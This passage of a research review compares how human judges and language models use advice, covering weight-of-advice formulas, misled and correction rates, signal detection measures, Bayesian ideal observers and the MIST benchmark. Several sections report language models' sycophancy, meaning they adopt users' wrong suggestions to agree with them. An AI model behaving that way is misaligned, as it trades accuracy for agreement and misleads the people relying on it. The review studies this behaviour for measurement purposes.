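# How human experts and language models handle misleading advice

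## The problem of misleading advice, for experts and for models

Advice is any suggested answer or supporting material that a decision maker receives from outside, such as a colleague's opinion, a software recommendation, a search result or a hint that a user types into a chatbot. Advice is misleading if it points to a wrong answer, whether or not anyone meant to deceive. Psychologists have studied for decades how people use advice. Language models, which are programs trained on large amounts of text to respond to or continue text, now work from users' remarks, retrieved documents and other models' output. Researchers have begun to study them in much the same way as people.

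A dermatologist may correctly identify a dark spot in a magnified image as a melanoma, a dangerous skin cancer, then change the diagnosis to nevus, an ordinary mole, after a classification program gives that label. In the study *Artificial Intelligence and Its Effect on Dermatologists’ Accuracy*, twelve board-certified dermatologists each classified 100 such images, first alone and then with a program's support, and they sometimes abandoned a correct diagnosis for the program's wrong one.

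A language model might receive a text prompt that describes the same spot and offers a choice between melanoma and nevus, and answer melanoma. In a fresh session, it might receive the same prompt plus one line giving a classification program's rating of nevus, and answer nevus. The evidence about the skin is identical in the two prompts, so the added line must account for the change, apart from random variation between runs.

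Researchers use the term "judge" for whoever receives the advice and gives the final answer. Here the judge is the dermatologist in one case and the model in the other.

### Why distrust is no remedy

Teaching the judge to ignore the program, an obvious response, also discards the program's correct advice. In an invented example, a dermatologist working alone gets 70 of 100 images right and the program gets 80 right. Both are right on 60, only the dermatologist is right on 10, only the program is right on 20, and both are wrong on 10. A dermatologist who always follows the program gets 80 right, and one who always ignores it gets 70. If the program were less accurate than the dermatologist, ignoring it would be the better policy, but under either policy the pair does only as well as one member working alone and makes no use of the other's knowledge.

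A dermatologist who could tell when the program was right would reach 90. This is selective trust, which means following advice when it is right and rejecting it when it is wrong. It is demanding because the dermatologist and the program disagree on 30 images, and the dermatologist has to settle more than 20 of those correctly to do better than by always following the program.

Two rates distinguish following wrong advice from failing to use right advice. The misled rate is the share of answers, among those that were right without advice, that become wrong after wrong advice. The correction rate is the share of answers, among those that were wrong without advice, that become right after right advice. A judge who ignores all advice has the best possible misled rate, zero, but also the worst possible correction rate, zero. Measuring only the misled rate would therefore miss this judge's failure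 to use right advice.

In *Learning When to Trust via Selective Context Preference Optimization*, Sun, Chow and colleagues (2026) point out that a language model that ignores all context looks robust if a test compares only clean prompts with prompts that carry wrong hints. They want a model to do all of the following: reject misleading signals without getting worse at plain questions, benefit from correct context, and remain unaffected by irrelevant context. They also distinguish this aim from computer security, where the right response to an untrusted instruction is often to refuse it. A judge of advice still has to produce the correct answer, which the advice sometimes contains.

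The review *Dermoscopy at an Inflection Point* suggests that decision support may help clinicians most when they are moderately uncertain, but warns that incorrect or overconfident output can mislead them.

### The judge-advisor experiment

Most of what psychologists know about advice comes from one experimental design, introduced in *Cueing and Cognitive Conflict in Judge-Advisor Decision Making* (Sniezek and Buckley, 1995). *The Consequences of Disregarding Advice in Judge-Advisor Systems* (Treffenstädt, 2017) explains that the design filled a gap between research on group decisions, which mostly looked at equals who had to agree, and research on individual decisions, which left other people out. Taking advice fits neither, because several people contribute but one of them decides and is responsible for the result.

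In the experiment, the judge first answers a question alone. The experimenter then shows the judge an adviser's answer, and the judge gives a final answer, which may repeat the first, adopt the adviser's or fall somewhere in between. The experimenter can see how the advice affected the judge by comparing the first and final answers.

The judge answers one of two kinds of question. In a choice task, which Chang (2014) describes in *Is It Best to Have It All*, the judge picks from a list of options, and the advice either changes the pick or does not. In an estimation task, the judge gives a number. Schultze and Chen (2025) list typical examples in *The development of a task to study advice taking across nations*: the calories in a food, the date of a historical event and the distance between two cities. Numbers are convenient because the judge can move part of the way toward the advice. If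 the judge first estimates 300 calories, the adviser says 400 and the judge's final estimate is 330, the judge has moved three tenths of the distance, so the weight on advice is 0.3. The weight is 0 if the judge does not move and 1 if the judge fully adopts the advice.

Whether 0.3 is a good weight depends on how much the advice was worth, which is hard to establish with ordinary trivia questions. Schultze and Chen built a task that fixes this in advance. Judge and adviser each receive several imperfect measurements of an unknown quantity, all equally reliable and independent of one another. If both have the same number of measurements, the best weight on the adviser's estimate is 0.5. If the adviser has three and the judge has one, it is 0.75, provided that each averages their own measurements. This is a simple case of an ideal observer, a mathematical model of a judge that combines its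 own evidence with the advice according to how reliable each is, using Bayes' rule, the formula for updating a belief on new evidence. It gives a standard for selective trust that does not depend on how well people perform.

Treffenstädt notes that many studies reduce the adviser to a series of computer-generated numbers, or to answers that participants gave in an earlier experiment. Kämmer, Choshen-Hillel and colleagues (2023) reviewed 143 studies in *A Systematic Review of Empirical Studies on Advice-Based Decisions* and observed that judge and adviser in the laboratory are usually anonymous, have no past or future relationship, and finish within minutes. In organisations, they mostly know each other, hold positions, and may take months over a decision.

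### The same experiment with a model

Each part of the design has a counterpart in tests of language models.

| Part | Person | Model |
|---|---|---|
| First answer | The judge answers alone | The model answers the question with no added context |
| Advice | The experimenter shows an adviser's answer | The tester adds a hint, document or comment to the prompt |
| Final answer | The judge keeps or revises the first answer | The model answers the prompt that contains the addition |
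| What the judge knows of the source | A description, or experience over earlier rounds | Whatever the prompt states, plus general knowledge from training |

Sun and colleagues' test, MIST, follows this pattern closely. It has 1,000 questions, each in four versions: one with no added context, one with misleading context, one with correct context, and one with context that is on topic but gives no clue to the answer. The question and its correct answer are the same in all four. The added text may be presented as a user's belief, a forum reply, a search snippet, a lecture note or an entry in an answer key. The fourth version has no equivalent in the standard human procedure, but it is a useful control because extra text might disturb a model even when it doesn't suggest an answer. The paper's main measure, SC2W ("signal-induced correct-to-wrong"), is the same as the misled rate.

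MIST tests only part of selective trust. The annotators wrote the correct context in the same style as the misleading context, with the same type of source and about the same air of confidence. A model therefore cannot tell good suggestions from bad by their source and has to check them against its own working. This is a fair test of that skill, but selective trust also involves knowing which sources to believe when one cannot check the answer oneself. A patient listening to a doctor depends almost entirely on this ability, and testing it requires sources that differ in reliability.

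### Names for the ways judges go wrong

The literature has separate names for errors in each direction, and most of them say something about who is giving the advice.

Egocentric discounting means giving one's own opinion more weight relative to advice than its accuracy warrants. A judge who knows more than the adviser should favour their own opinion, so favouring it is not always egocentric discounting.

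Algorithm aversion is a preference for human judgement over an algorithm that is at least as accurate. People with this preference would refuse a suggestion from a program that they would accept from a colleague. The opposite preference is called algorithm appreciation.

Automation bias means following an automated recommendation instead of checking for oneself, including when the recommendation is wrong. It includes acting on a false alarm and missing a problem because the system raised no alarm. The dermatologist in the opening example may have shown it, but a single changed answer cannot prove that, because honest reconsideration can also lead to a mistake.

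Epistemic vigilance means checking whether a source is competent and honest before believing it. Dan Sperber and colleagues set out the idea in their 2010 paper "Epistemic Vigilance". Competence and honesty need separate checks because a well-meaning source may be ignorant and an expert may have a motive to mislead.

In research on language models, sycophancy is a model's tendency to agree with the user rather than be accurate. A typical test states the user's belief in the prompt and measures whether the model repeats it instead of giving the correct answer. Sycophancy concerns only advice from the user, so a model that isn't sycophantic could still accept every document that a search engine returns.

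These terms describe patterns of behaviour without specifying their causes. The same person can show several of these patterns, for instance by discounting a colleague's estimate and later accepting a program's estimate without reading it.

### What it means to train a model

A model can change in a way that has no close parallel in people. Everything it can do depends on a very large set of numbers, called parameters, which training adjusts. In the first and longest stage, developers have the model predict each next piece of an enormous body of text from what came before. After each batch of predictions, a procedure adjusts the parameters slightly to make the actual text more probable.

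Fine-tuning continues this process on a smaller collection that developers have chosen for a purpose. To improve diagnosis, they might use several thousand case descriptions, each with a well-reasoned correct answer, which would make the model more likely to produce similar answers.

Preference training uses pairs of responses to the same prompt, one marked as better. In the melanoma case, the prompt would include the program's wrong label, nevus. The better response would give reasoning that leads to melanoma, and the worse one would repeat the program's label. A common method, direct preference optimisation (DPO), makes the better response more probable relative to the worse one. It compares the probabilities of both responses with those under a frozen copy of the original model, which discourages larger changes than the pairs require.

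What a model learns depends on the pairs it is trained on. If every prompt contains a wrong hint, the best policy is always to ignore hints, and Sun and colleagues argue that such training only teaches the model to distrust all hints. They also note that preference training can have the opposite effect when it rewards agreement with the user over truth.

All of this differs from rewording a prompt or asking the model to answer twice, which leaves the parameters as they were.

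### Where people and models differ

The parallel between the two experiments is close enough to be useful, but it fails in several places that affect any comparison.

A person in the judge-advisor experiment remembers their first answer and may want to defend it. A model in a test like MIST answers without advice in one session and receives the advice in another, so it has no earlier answer to defend. Researchers have studied this difference directly in people. *Pushing away from representative advice* (Rader, Soll and Larrick, 2015) compared people who formed a judgement before receiving advice with people who received the advice first. *Exploiting the Wisdom of Others to Make Better Decisions* (Yaniv and Choshen-Hillel, 2012) compared calorie estimates from people who could form their own view beforehand with estimates from people who could not. The order affects the final answer, so a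 fair comparison between people and models has to use the same order for both. Either the model answers first and gets the advice later in the same conversation, or the people see the advice from the start.

A second difficulty is that people recognise a question they have already seen. Human studies therefore have to give the four versions of a question to different people or accept that a person's second answer builds on the first. A tester can give a model all four versions in separate sessions, and nothing carries over between them.

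People also remember their past experience with an adviser. A dermatologist who has worked with a program for a year has some idea of when it fails. A language model usually has only general knowledge about such programs, unless someone puts that program's record into the prompt.

Concern for reputation may also affect how people use advice. The explanations that Kämmer and colleagues collect include the fear of looking incompetent by relying on others and the fear that rejecting advice will signal distrust. Treffenstädt reports that the psychologists Harvey and Fischer suggested that judges give advice at least token weight to keep advisers offering it. These motives have nothing to do with whether the advice is correct. A model has no career to protect, although training can leave it with a habit of agreement that looks much like politeness. Anonymous laboratory experiments remove most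 of these pressures from people too, so they probably resemble the model's situation more closely than a hospital does, but are a weaker guide to what experts do at work.

### The order of work

The first step in improving how a model handles advice is to choose the measures, because a measure that counts only resistance will favour a model that ignores all advice. The second is to review how far people, and experts in particular, under-use good advice and follow bad advice. The third is to measure the model in the same terms, with right advice as well as wrong. A direct comparison makes sense only after these steps, and it requires a shared task and a human baseline, meaning the measured performance of a defined group of people on the test given to the model. The comparison informs the choice of target, which might be the human level, the ideal observer or something else. It is then worth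 changing the procedure before changing the model, for example by having the model answer before it sees the advice, since a new procedure is easy to try and undo. Training comes last, when the measures are good enough to show whether the model has learned to select good advice or just ignores advice in general.

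## Measuring whether good advice is told from bad

### How far an estimate moves

When the answer is a number, researchers usually measure how far the judge moves towards the advice. Love, Gronau and colleagues (2024), in *In human–machine trust, humans rely on a simple averaging strategy*, give the standard formula:

$$\text{weight on advice} = \frac{\text{final answer} - \text{first answer}}{\text{advice} - \text{first answer}}$$

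Suppose a judge's first estimate is 100, the adviser says 140 and the final estimate is 112. The judge has moved 12 of a possible 40, so the weight is 0.3.

The weight measures how much the advice influenced the judge, but the formula does not include the correct answer. The weight is 0.3 whether that answer is 150 or 95. If it is 150, the judge moved in the right direction and should have gone further. If it is 95, the first estimate was nearly right and the advice made the estimate worse. A researcher needs another standard to decide how much influence the advice deserved.

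Averaging the weights can also hide differences in how people use advice. Love and colleagues report that studies typically find a mean of about 0.3, which could come from a judge who moves 30% of the way toward the advice on every question or from one who ignores it on 70% of questions and copies it on the rest. When the psychologists Soll and Larrick plotted individual weights, they found peaks at 0, 0.5 and 1, which suggests that people were mixing strategies. Vodrahalli, Daneshjou and colleagues (2022), in *Do Humans Trust Advice More if it Comes from AI?*, gave crowdworkers identical advice labelled as coming from either humans or an AI. The label affected how often people changed their answers, but those who did change used the advice in much the same way under both labels. It is therefore worth reporting both the share of answers that changed and how far those answers moved.

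The formula is undefined when the first answer equals the advice. In *Why Does Advice Discounting Occur?*, this happened in 0.67% of cases, which the researchers treated as missing. Another 2.67% of weights fell below 0 or above 1, and they changed these to 0 or 1, whichever was nearer. Vodrahalli and colleagues instead allowed weights from −5 to 5, to keep cases where someone ended up more confident than the advice. Extreme weights arise easily when the advice is close to the first answer. For example, a first estimate of 100, advice of 102 and a final estimate of 106 give a weight of 3.

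### Which answers change

When the judge chooses from a list, the first answer, the advice and the final answer can each be right or wrong, which gives eight combinations. Studies differ in which of these they count. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) reviewed 22 experiments on people with AI advisers. Eight reported how often the final answer agreed with the advice, and eight reported how often people switched their answer after seeing it. Neither measure distinguishes following right advice from following wrong advice.

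About ten of the studies counted any wrong final answer after wrong advice as over-reliance. This includes cases where the judge had already given the same wrong answer alone, so the advice changed nothing. Schemmer, Kühl and colleagues (2023), in *Appropriate Reliance on AI Advice*, avoid this by recording the first answer and leaving out every case where the advice merely confirms it. They then calculate two ratios:

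$$\text{relative AI reliance} = \frac{\text{first wrong, advice right, final right}}{\text{first wrong, advice right}}$$

$$\text{relative self-reliance} = \frac{\text{first right, advice wrong, final right}}{\text{first right, advice wrong}}$$

Relative AI reliance is the correction rate. Relative self-reliance is the share of right answers that survive wrong advice, so the misled rate is 1 minus this figure. SC2W, the main measure in Sun and colleagues' MIST test, has the same structure:

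$$\text{SC2W} = \frac{\text{right without context, wrong with misleading context}}{\text{right without context}}$$

Every MIST question has a misleading version, so the model is also given wrong advice on every question it gets right alone. The denominator therefore counts the same kind of case as the denominator of Schemmer and colleagues' self-reliance ratio.

Schemmer and colleagues' results show why the two rates should be read together. About 200 participants judged whether hotel reviews were genuine or fake, then saw a program's answer and could revise their own. When the program gave no explanation, relative self-reliance was 71.9%, which the researchers took as a sign that participants could recognise wrong advice. But the correction rate was 29.6% and the misled rate was 28.1%, so participants who disagreed with the program switched to its answer about equally often whether it was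 right or wrong. They mostly kept their own answers, with little sign that they were telling good advice from bad. When the program also highlighted the words that had influenced its answer, the correction rate rose to 38.9% and the misled rate was about 31%, which is at least a modest improvement in telling the two apart.

The same problem arises with models. *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?* (Shapira, Cheng and Orgad, 2026) measured how often two Claude models adopted a suggested answer that contradicted their own. Half of the suggested answers were correct. When the suggestion came from the user, Opus 5 adopted it 21% of the time and Sonnet 5 did so 78% of the time, so a test of sycophancy would rate Opus 5 as far less sycophantic. But when the suggestion came from a source the prompt described as trustworthy, Opus 5 still adopted it only 27% of the time, compared with 98%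 for Sonnet 5. Much of Opus 5's apparent resistance to users could therefore be a general reluctance to revise its answers.

Both rates have limits even when a study reports them together. They cover different questions for different judges, because judges differ in which questions they answer correctly without advice. If a model answers 96% of MIST's 1,000 questions correctly without context, its correction rate must be estimated from the other 40, which are probably unusual. Neither rate counts cases where a judge starts with one wrong answer and receives a different wrong answer as advice, which can happen when a question has three or more options.

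### The four matched conditions

MIST's four versions of each question let researchers distinguish several reasons for a wrong answer. The annotators wrote them under strict rules. The plain question must be answerable on its own. The misleading text must point to a plausible wrong answer without adding facts that would make it correct. The irrelevant text has a similar length and the same kind of source as the misleading text, but must not mention any decisive number, name or option letter.

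The table shows how four invented models would score, each of which answers 80% of questions correctly without context.

| Model | No context | Misleading | Correct | Irrelevant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ignores all context | 80% | 80% | 80% | 80% |
| Adopts every suggestion | 80% | 0% | 100% | 80% |
| Makes more mistakes when any text is added | 80% | 65% | 65% | 65% |
| Selects well | 80% | 78% | 95% | 80% |

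The version without context shows how well the model does alone, so readers don't mistake ignorance for susceptibility. The version with correct context detects a model that ignores all context, which would otherwise have the best score in the table. The version with irrelevant context detects a model whose score drops when extra text is added. If a test had only the first two columns, this model's drop from 80% to 65% would look like a response to the wrong suggestion.

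Accuracy with correct context includes questions the model could already answer, so it is not a correction rate. The model that selects well gains 15 of a possible 20 points. If it keeps all its original right answers, its correction rate is 75%. A tester who has the individual answers can calculate the rate directly.

### Discrimination and readiness to accept

Two judges can be equally good at telling right advice from wrong and still have different misled rates, if one is readier to accept advice of any kind. Signal detection theory, a mathematical account of yes-or-no decisions under uncertainty, separates this readiness from the ability to tell right advice from wrong, called discrimination. It assumes that a judge is more or less convinced that the advice is right, and accepts it when this conviction passes a threshold. Conviction tends to be higher when the advice is right. Discrimination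 is the gap between average conviction for right advice and for wrong advice. The lower the threshold, the readier the judge is to accept advice.

Basta, Haghighi and colleagues (2026), in *Correction or Manipulation?*, applied this to seven language models whose answers a simulated user disputed. If H is the share of right challenges that a model accepts and F is the share of wrong ones, then

$$d' = z(H) - z(F), \qquad c = -\tfrac{1}{2}\,[z(H) + z(F)]$$

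Here z turns a proportion into a position on the normal curve, measured in standard deviations from the middle, so 50% becomes 0, 84% becomes about 1 and 16% becomes about −1. A higher d′ means better discrimination. A negative c means the judge accepts advice readily, and a positive c means the judge is reluctant to accept it. On two-option questions, H is the correction rate and F is the misled rate.

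| Invented judge | Correction rate | Misled rate | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reluctant | 50% | 16% | 1.0 | 0.5 |
| Neutral | 69% | 31% | 1.0 | 0 |
| Ready | 84% | 50% | 1.0 | −0.5 |

These judges discriminate equally well, although their misled rates range from 16% to 50%. The same formula gives low d′ values for Schemmer and colleagues' group averages, about 0.04 without explanations and 0.23 with them.

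The distinction matters most when someone claims to have made a person or model better at judging advice. Basta and colleagues instructed models to change an answer only for reasons that held up on re-examination. With GPT-6 Luna, this raised c by 0.82 when the user claimed authority. The model gave way less often to both right and wrong users, and its discrimination did not improve. Mishra, Holstein and colleagues (2026), in *When Modalities (Dis)Agree*, found a shift in the other direction among 240 people judging used-car prices. Some participants could see that the AI system's assessment from photographs matched its assessment from the car's specifications. They followed its advice more often but were no better at spotting its errors. The advice was right 75% of the time whether or not the two assessments matched.

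The value of d′ becomes unstable when either rate is close to 0 or 100%, and Basta and colleagues did not interpret it for Llama 3.3 70B, which gave way in at least 96% of conversations whether the advice was right or wrong. The formula also assumes that conviction varies equally for right and wrong advice, which they did not test. More importantly, H is measured on questions the model gets wrong alone, and F on questions it gets right. If a model is less sure of its wrong answers, it may give them up more easily without examining the advice, and this alone would raise d′. Giving up doubtful answers more easily is useful, but it is different from recognising a bad argument.

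### What an ideal observer would do

The misled rate, the correction rate and d′ all sort cases by whether the advice turned out to be right, which the judge cannot know at the time. A judge who reasons well can still follow good evidence to a wrong answer or reject an unsupported claim that turns out to be true. In *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance*, Guo, Wu and colleagues (2024) object that defining good reliance as "follow it when right, reject it when wrong" has no proper statistical basis. Shapira and colleagues likewise argue that whether a change of answer is justified depends on the support available when the judge makes it.

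The ideal observer gives a standard that uses only what the judge could know. Take a question with two options. The judge's first answer has a probability p of being right, the adviser is right with probability r, and the adviser's errors are independent of the judge's. If the adviser disagrees, either the judge is right and the adviser wrong, with probability p(1 − r), or the judge is wrong and the adviser right, with probability (1 − p)r. Bayes' rule compares the two:

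$$P(\text{first answer right} \mid \text{adviser disagrees}) = \frac{p(1-r)}{p(1-r) + (1-p)r}$$

Suppose the judge's first answer has an 80% chance of being right (p = 0.8), and an adviser who is right 70% of the time (r = 0.7) disagrees. The numerator is 0.8 × 0.3 = 0.24, and the other term in the denominator is 0.2 × 0.7 = 0.14. The first answer now has a 0.24/0.38 = 63% chance of being right, so the judge should keep it, but with less confidence than before. If the adviser is right 90% of the time, the terms are 0.08 and 0.18, the chance falls to 31%, and the judge should switch. In general, the judge should switch when r is greater than p.

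Aiming for a misled rate of zero can therefore lower a judge's score. Suppose that the judge is 80% sure of every answer, the adviser is right 90% of the time, and the judge has nothing else to go on. The best policy is to switch to the adviser's answer at every disagreement. Over 100 questions, the judge will lose 8 of the 80 answers that were right and correct 18 of the 20 that were wrong. The final score is 90, with a misled rate of 100% among the cases where the adviser erred. Refusing all advice would reduce that rate to zero, but the score would fall to 80.

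A judge can do better by knowing which of its answers are more likely to be wrong. Suppose the same judge is 95% sure on half the questions and 65% sure on the rest, and both figures are accurate. With the 90% adviser, the judge should keep the answers it is 95% sure of and take the adviser's answers on the rest. The misled rate then falls to 41%, the correction rate is 88%, and the final score rises to 92.5%. This gives a d′ of about 1.4, even though the judge has not examined the content of the advice. Checking the content could reduce the misled rate further. On many MIST questions, a model can do this by working through the arithmetic or rereading the passage. A low misled rate is therefore a more reasonable aim on those questions than on ones where the judge must rely on the source.

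Guo and colleagues use an ideal decision maker of this kind to find out why accuracy falls short. The invented dermatologist is right on 70 of 100 images, and the program is right on 80 and disagrees on 30. Suppose the dermatologist feels sure on 10 of those 30 and is right on 7 of them, but is right on only 3 of the other 20. Keeping the sure answers and following the program on the rest gives 84 correct. This is the best score the dermatologist could realistically reach, though perfect knowledge would allow 90. A dermatologist who always follows the program scores 80, losing 4 points by relying on it too much. Another who follows it on 20 disagreements picked at random relies on it as often as the ideal decision maker but scores only about 77. Guo and colleagues call this shortfall from 84 discrimination loss. Telling this second dermatologist to trust the program more or less would not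 address the problem.

With language models, the calculation can use the probabilities that a model assigns to its possible answers. Kumaran, Fleming and colleagues (2025), in *How Overconfidence in Initial Choices and Underconfidence Under Criticism Modulate Change*, asked models to choose between two latitudes for a city, then gave them the answer of a fictitious adviser with a stated accuracy. Because the formula needs an accurate value of p, they first rescaled the main model's probabilities to match how often it was right. They then divided each observed change in confidence by the change that Bayes' rule required. The models gave far too much weight to advice that contradicted them, compared with advice that agreed with them.

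A model can come close to the ideal answer without reasoning well. *BASIL* (2025) compared models' probabilities with Bayesian ones, with and without social pressure from a user. Giving in to the user increased the error when a model had overreacted to the evidence, but usually reduced it when the model had underreacted, because the two faults partly cancelled out.

### Where tests go wrong

A test with only wrong hints rewards a judge for rejecting every hint, and even a test with both kinds can have an unrealistic mix. Schemmer and colleagues' program was 86% accurate, but they selected equal numbers of its right and wrong verdicts for the experiment. At 50% accuracy on a two-option question, the program's advice is no better than chance on average, and an ideal observer who knew this would ignore it. The misled rate from such a test measures how vulnerable a judge is to wrong advice, but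 the harm also depends on how often wrong advice occurs. If the misled rate is 20% and the adviser is wrong 5% of the time, the judge loses about 1% of its right answers. Sun and colleagues similarly warn that MIST's rates are not natural failure frequencies.

Answers that vary on repetition can inflate both rates. If a model has a 60% chance of answering a type of question correctly each time, 40% of its right answers will be wrong on a second attempt without any advice, and a test that doesn't account for this would report a misled rate of 40%. Basta and colleagues kept only questions that a model answered the same way four times. Even then, models changed between 0 and 21% of their right answers and between 3% and 40% of their wrong ones when merely asked to double-check. Every test should include such a control. MIST uses a single fixed random seed, so its SC2W figures include an unknown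 amount of this variation. Counting right-to-wrong changes under the irrelevant context would give a rough baseline.

If nobody records the first answers, neither rate can be calculated. A group that scores 60% after wrong advice may have scored 60% before it and lost nothing, or scored 100% and lost 40 points. But recording a first answer can change the result. In Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues' *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (2018), people estimated apartment prices with help from a program. Among those who could see how the program worked, participants who had first made their own estimate were better at correcting its mistakes than participants in earlier experiments who had not. Kumaran and colleagues' main model changed its answer 32.5% of the time when its first answer was hidden from it and 13.1% when the answer was visible. Researchers who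 report a misled rate should therefore state whether the judge could see or remember its first answer.

Finally, advice is often less independent than the calculation assumes. Suppose a judge who is 80% sure meets two advisers, each right 70% of the time, who both disagree with the judge's answer. If their errors are independent, the chance that the judge's answer is right falls to 42%, and the judge should switch. If the second adviser copied the first, the chance is still 63%, and the judge should keep the answer. Two web pages with the same origin are not independent either, nor are two models trained on much the same data. Kumaran and colleagues' prompt described the adviser as a model trained on exactly the same dataset, which gives reason to expect shared errors, but their formula treats the errors as independent. Part of the gap between a judge and the ideal observer may therefore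 come from the ideal observer's assumptions.

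## When people and experts give good advice too little weight

### How large the shortfall is

People usually move less than halfway towards advice that is about as good as their own judgement. Love and colleagues give a typical mean weight of 0.3, based on experiments such as Harvey and Fischer's (1997) and Yaniv and Kleinberger's (2000). *A meta-analysis of the weight of advice in decision-making* (Bailey, Leon and colleagues, 2022) pooled 346 results from 17,296 participants and found a somewhat higher mean of 0.39, with a 95% confidence interval of 0.37 to 0.42. The true figure may be lower, because tests for unpublished studies suggested that some with low weights were missing, and because researchers usually count a move away from the advice as 0, which raises the mean.

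The usual standard is 0.5, because averaging two equally good and independent estimates cancels part of the error in each. The cost of falling short of it is easy to calculate. Suppose that judge and adviser each have an average squared error of 1, and that neither tends to guess too high or too low. If the judge puts weight w on the advice, the squared error of the final answer averages

$$(1-w)^2 + w^2$$

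Relative to the judge's first estimate, the expected squared error is 1 if the judge ignores the advice, 0.50 at the ideal weight and 0.52 at a weight of 0.39. A judge who always moves 39% of the way toward the advice gets about 95% of the possible benefit. But a judge who ignores the advice on 61% of questions and copies it on the rest has the same mean weight and gets no benefit, because each final answer is one person's estimate. Individual weights often cluster at 0 and 1, so the real loss is probably larger than the 5% calculated from the mean.

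The loss also grows when the adviser is better than the judge thinks. If the adviser's squared error is a third of the judge's, the last term becomes w²/3 and the ideal weight is 0.75, for an error of 0.25. In Bailey and colleagues' data, people gave advisers a weight of 0.48 when the description suggested high quality, 0.37 when it was neutral and 0.32 when it suggested poor quality. A judge who mistook the adviser in this example for a poor one and gave a weight of 0.32 would have an error of 0.50, twice the minimum.

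When the researchers analysed several factors together, only the description of the adviser predicted the overall weight given to advice. Actual accuracy also predicted the weight when they tested it alone, but they could code it for only 35% of the results, so they left it out of the combined analysis. This weakens their conclusion that perceived accuracy matters and actual accuracy does not. They found no effect of age, gender or how individualistic the judge's country was, and they did not analyse the judge's expertise.

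### Why people favour their own answers

People may give advice too little weight because they know the reasons for their own answer but usually not the adviser's, so their own seems better supported. Another explanation is anchoring, in which people start from their first answer and adjust it too little. *Algorithm-based advice taking and clinical judgement* describes this as a failure to think enough about the advice. People may also overrate their own ability. These explanations are compatible, so it is hard to tell how much each contributes.

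In *Vigilant conservatism in evaluating communicated information* (Trouche, Johansson and colleagues, 2018), participants estimated life expectancy in eight countries, then saw each of their answers again next to one they were told came from another participant. On most questions the other answer was the correct figure, yet people moved only 16% to 23% of the way towards it. On one or two questions, the researchers secretly swapped the labels. In the second experiment, for example, a participant saw their own estimate for Japan presented as someone else's, and their estimate for Russia presented as their answer for Japan.

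If people favour their own answers because they remember good reasons for them, they should have given the "advice" on these questions a weight above 0.5, since it was really their own answer. The mean weight was 0.26 in that experiment and between 0.22 and 0.39 across all four experiments. People mostly stayed with whichever number they believed was theirs. These figures exclude the 16% to 32% of participants who said afterwards that they had noticed a swap.

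People might still have invented reasons for the false answer on the spot. To prevent this, the researchers asked for answers as quickly as possible in the fourth experiment, and the weight on advice stayed low. But the time pressure was mild, since participants took 5.4 seconds on average, compared with 6.3 in an earlier experiment. Trouche and colleagues argue that anchoring doesn't explain the low weight, because anchors fade quickly, whereas people still discount advice after doing other tasks in between. However, the false answer was on the screen while participants decided, and it could have served as a new anchor. On overconfidence, the researchers cite a study by Soll and Mannes, which found that judges overrated themselves, but that this didn't fully account for how much they discounted advice.

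They prefer the explanation that people are cautious by default about what others tell them, because others' interests differ from their own, and that trust or a good argument can overcome this caution. This is a form of epistemic vigilance. The experiments are consistent with this explanation, but they support it mainly by providing evidence against the alternatives.

Missing information about the adviser cannot fully explain why people underweight good advice either. In *Seeing Things Differently* (2025), Kumar, Tham and Steyvers had people estimate how many objects were in a jar, then showed them another person's estimate and the angle from which that person had seen the jar. Some angles were much better for counting, and a separate group could usually tell which. Participants gave more weight to advisers with a better view but still favoured their own estimates overall. They discounted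 the advice less when they thought it came from an AI system, although all the estimates came from people.

Whether people already have their own answer seems to matter a great deal to how they use advice. According to Trouche and colleagues, Yaniv and Choshen-Hillel found that people who could not form an opinion beforehand used advisers' estimates with little bias. *Why Does Advice Discounting Occur?* found that discounting depended on confidence in the first answer combined with low trust in the advice.

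### Whether people prefer human advice

Berkeley Dietvorst, Joseph Simmons and Cade Massey described algorithm aversion in 2015. Their participants chose whether to base their pay on a statistical model's forecasts or a person's. In one example, the forecasts were about how well business students would do. Participants who had first watched the model make forecasts, including wrong ones, were less likely to choose it than those who had not, even if they had seen it do better than the person.

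In 2019 Jennifer Logg, Julia Minson and Don Moore reported the opposite preference, algorithm appreciation. Lay people made numerical estimates, then received advice attributed to either an algorithm or other people. They moved their estimates further towards the advice when it was attributed to an algorithm. National-security professionals who regularly made forecasts gave the algorithm's advice less weight than lay people did, which made them less accurate.

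Dietvorst and colleagues' participants chose between forecasters after seeing mistakes, while Logg and colleagues' lay participants adjusted their estimates without having seen the algorithm fail. These differences in method do not fully explain why the results differed, because *Quantifying machine influence over human forecasters* cites research in which people adjusted less towards the same information when it was described as statistical.

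The type of task explains part of the disagreement. Fu and Hanaki (2024), in *Do people rely on ChatGPT more than their peers*, summarise work by Castelo and colleagues in which aversion was stronger on tasks that people saw as subjective. Vodrahalli and colleagues found the same pattern in experiments that labelled advice as human or AI. About two thirds of participants thought an AI would be better than the average person at dating paintings, and 80% thought people would be better at spotting sarcasm. Participants changed more answers under the AI label on paintings and under the human label on sarcasm. On paintings, the same advice raised accuracy by 11.8 percentage points under the AI label but only 7.1 under the human label.

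Fu and Hanaki (revised February 2026) compared ChatGPT with human advisers in their own experiment. Students in Osaka read 30 news articles, some partly or wholly written by an older language model, and estimated what percentage of each a human had written. They then saw an estimate from GPT-4 or another student and could revise their own.

| Adviser | When | Mean weight on advice | Mean accuracy of advice |
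|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | 2023–24 | 0.59 | 72.1% |
| Other students | 2023–24 | 0.33 | 71.9% |
| Linguists | 2025 | 0.55 | 69.2% |
| ChatGPT | 2025 | 0.51 | 72.2% |
| Earlier students | 2025 | 0.32 | 71.6% |

Accuracy here is 100% minus the average distance from the true percentage, so someone who always answered 50 would score 60.3%. In the first wave, ChatGPT and the students gave almost equally accurate advice, but participants gave ChatGPT's advice nearly twice the weight. Their accuracy rose by 3.1 points with advice from ChatGPT and 1.4 points with advice from other students. Fu and Hanaki attribute the difference mainly to ChatGPT's better advice, but the two sources were so close in average accuracy that the extra weight is at least as plausible a reason.

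In 2025 participants gave the most weight to the linguists, whose advice was the least accurate. Unlike the students, the linguists were not paid for accuracy, so this is not a fair test of their skill, but participants did not know that. The researchers suggest that the fall in the weight given to ChatGPT's advice, from 0.59 to 0.51, may reflect changing beliefs about AI detection. The fall also shows that a measured preference for or against AI advice can go out of date within two years.

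### How people react to an algorithm's mistakes

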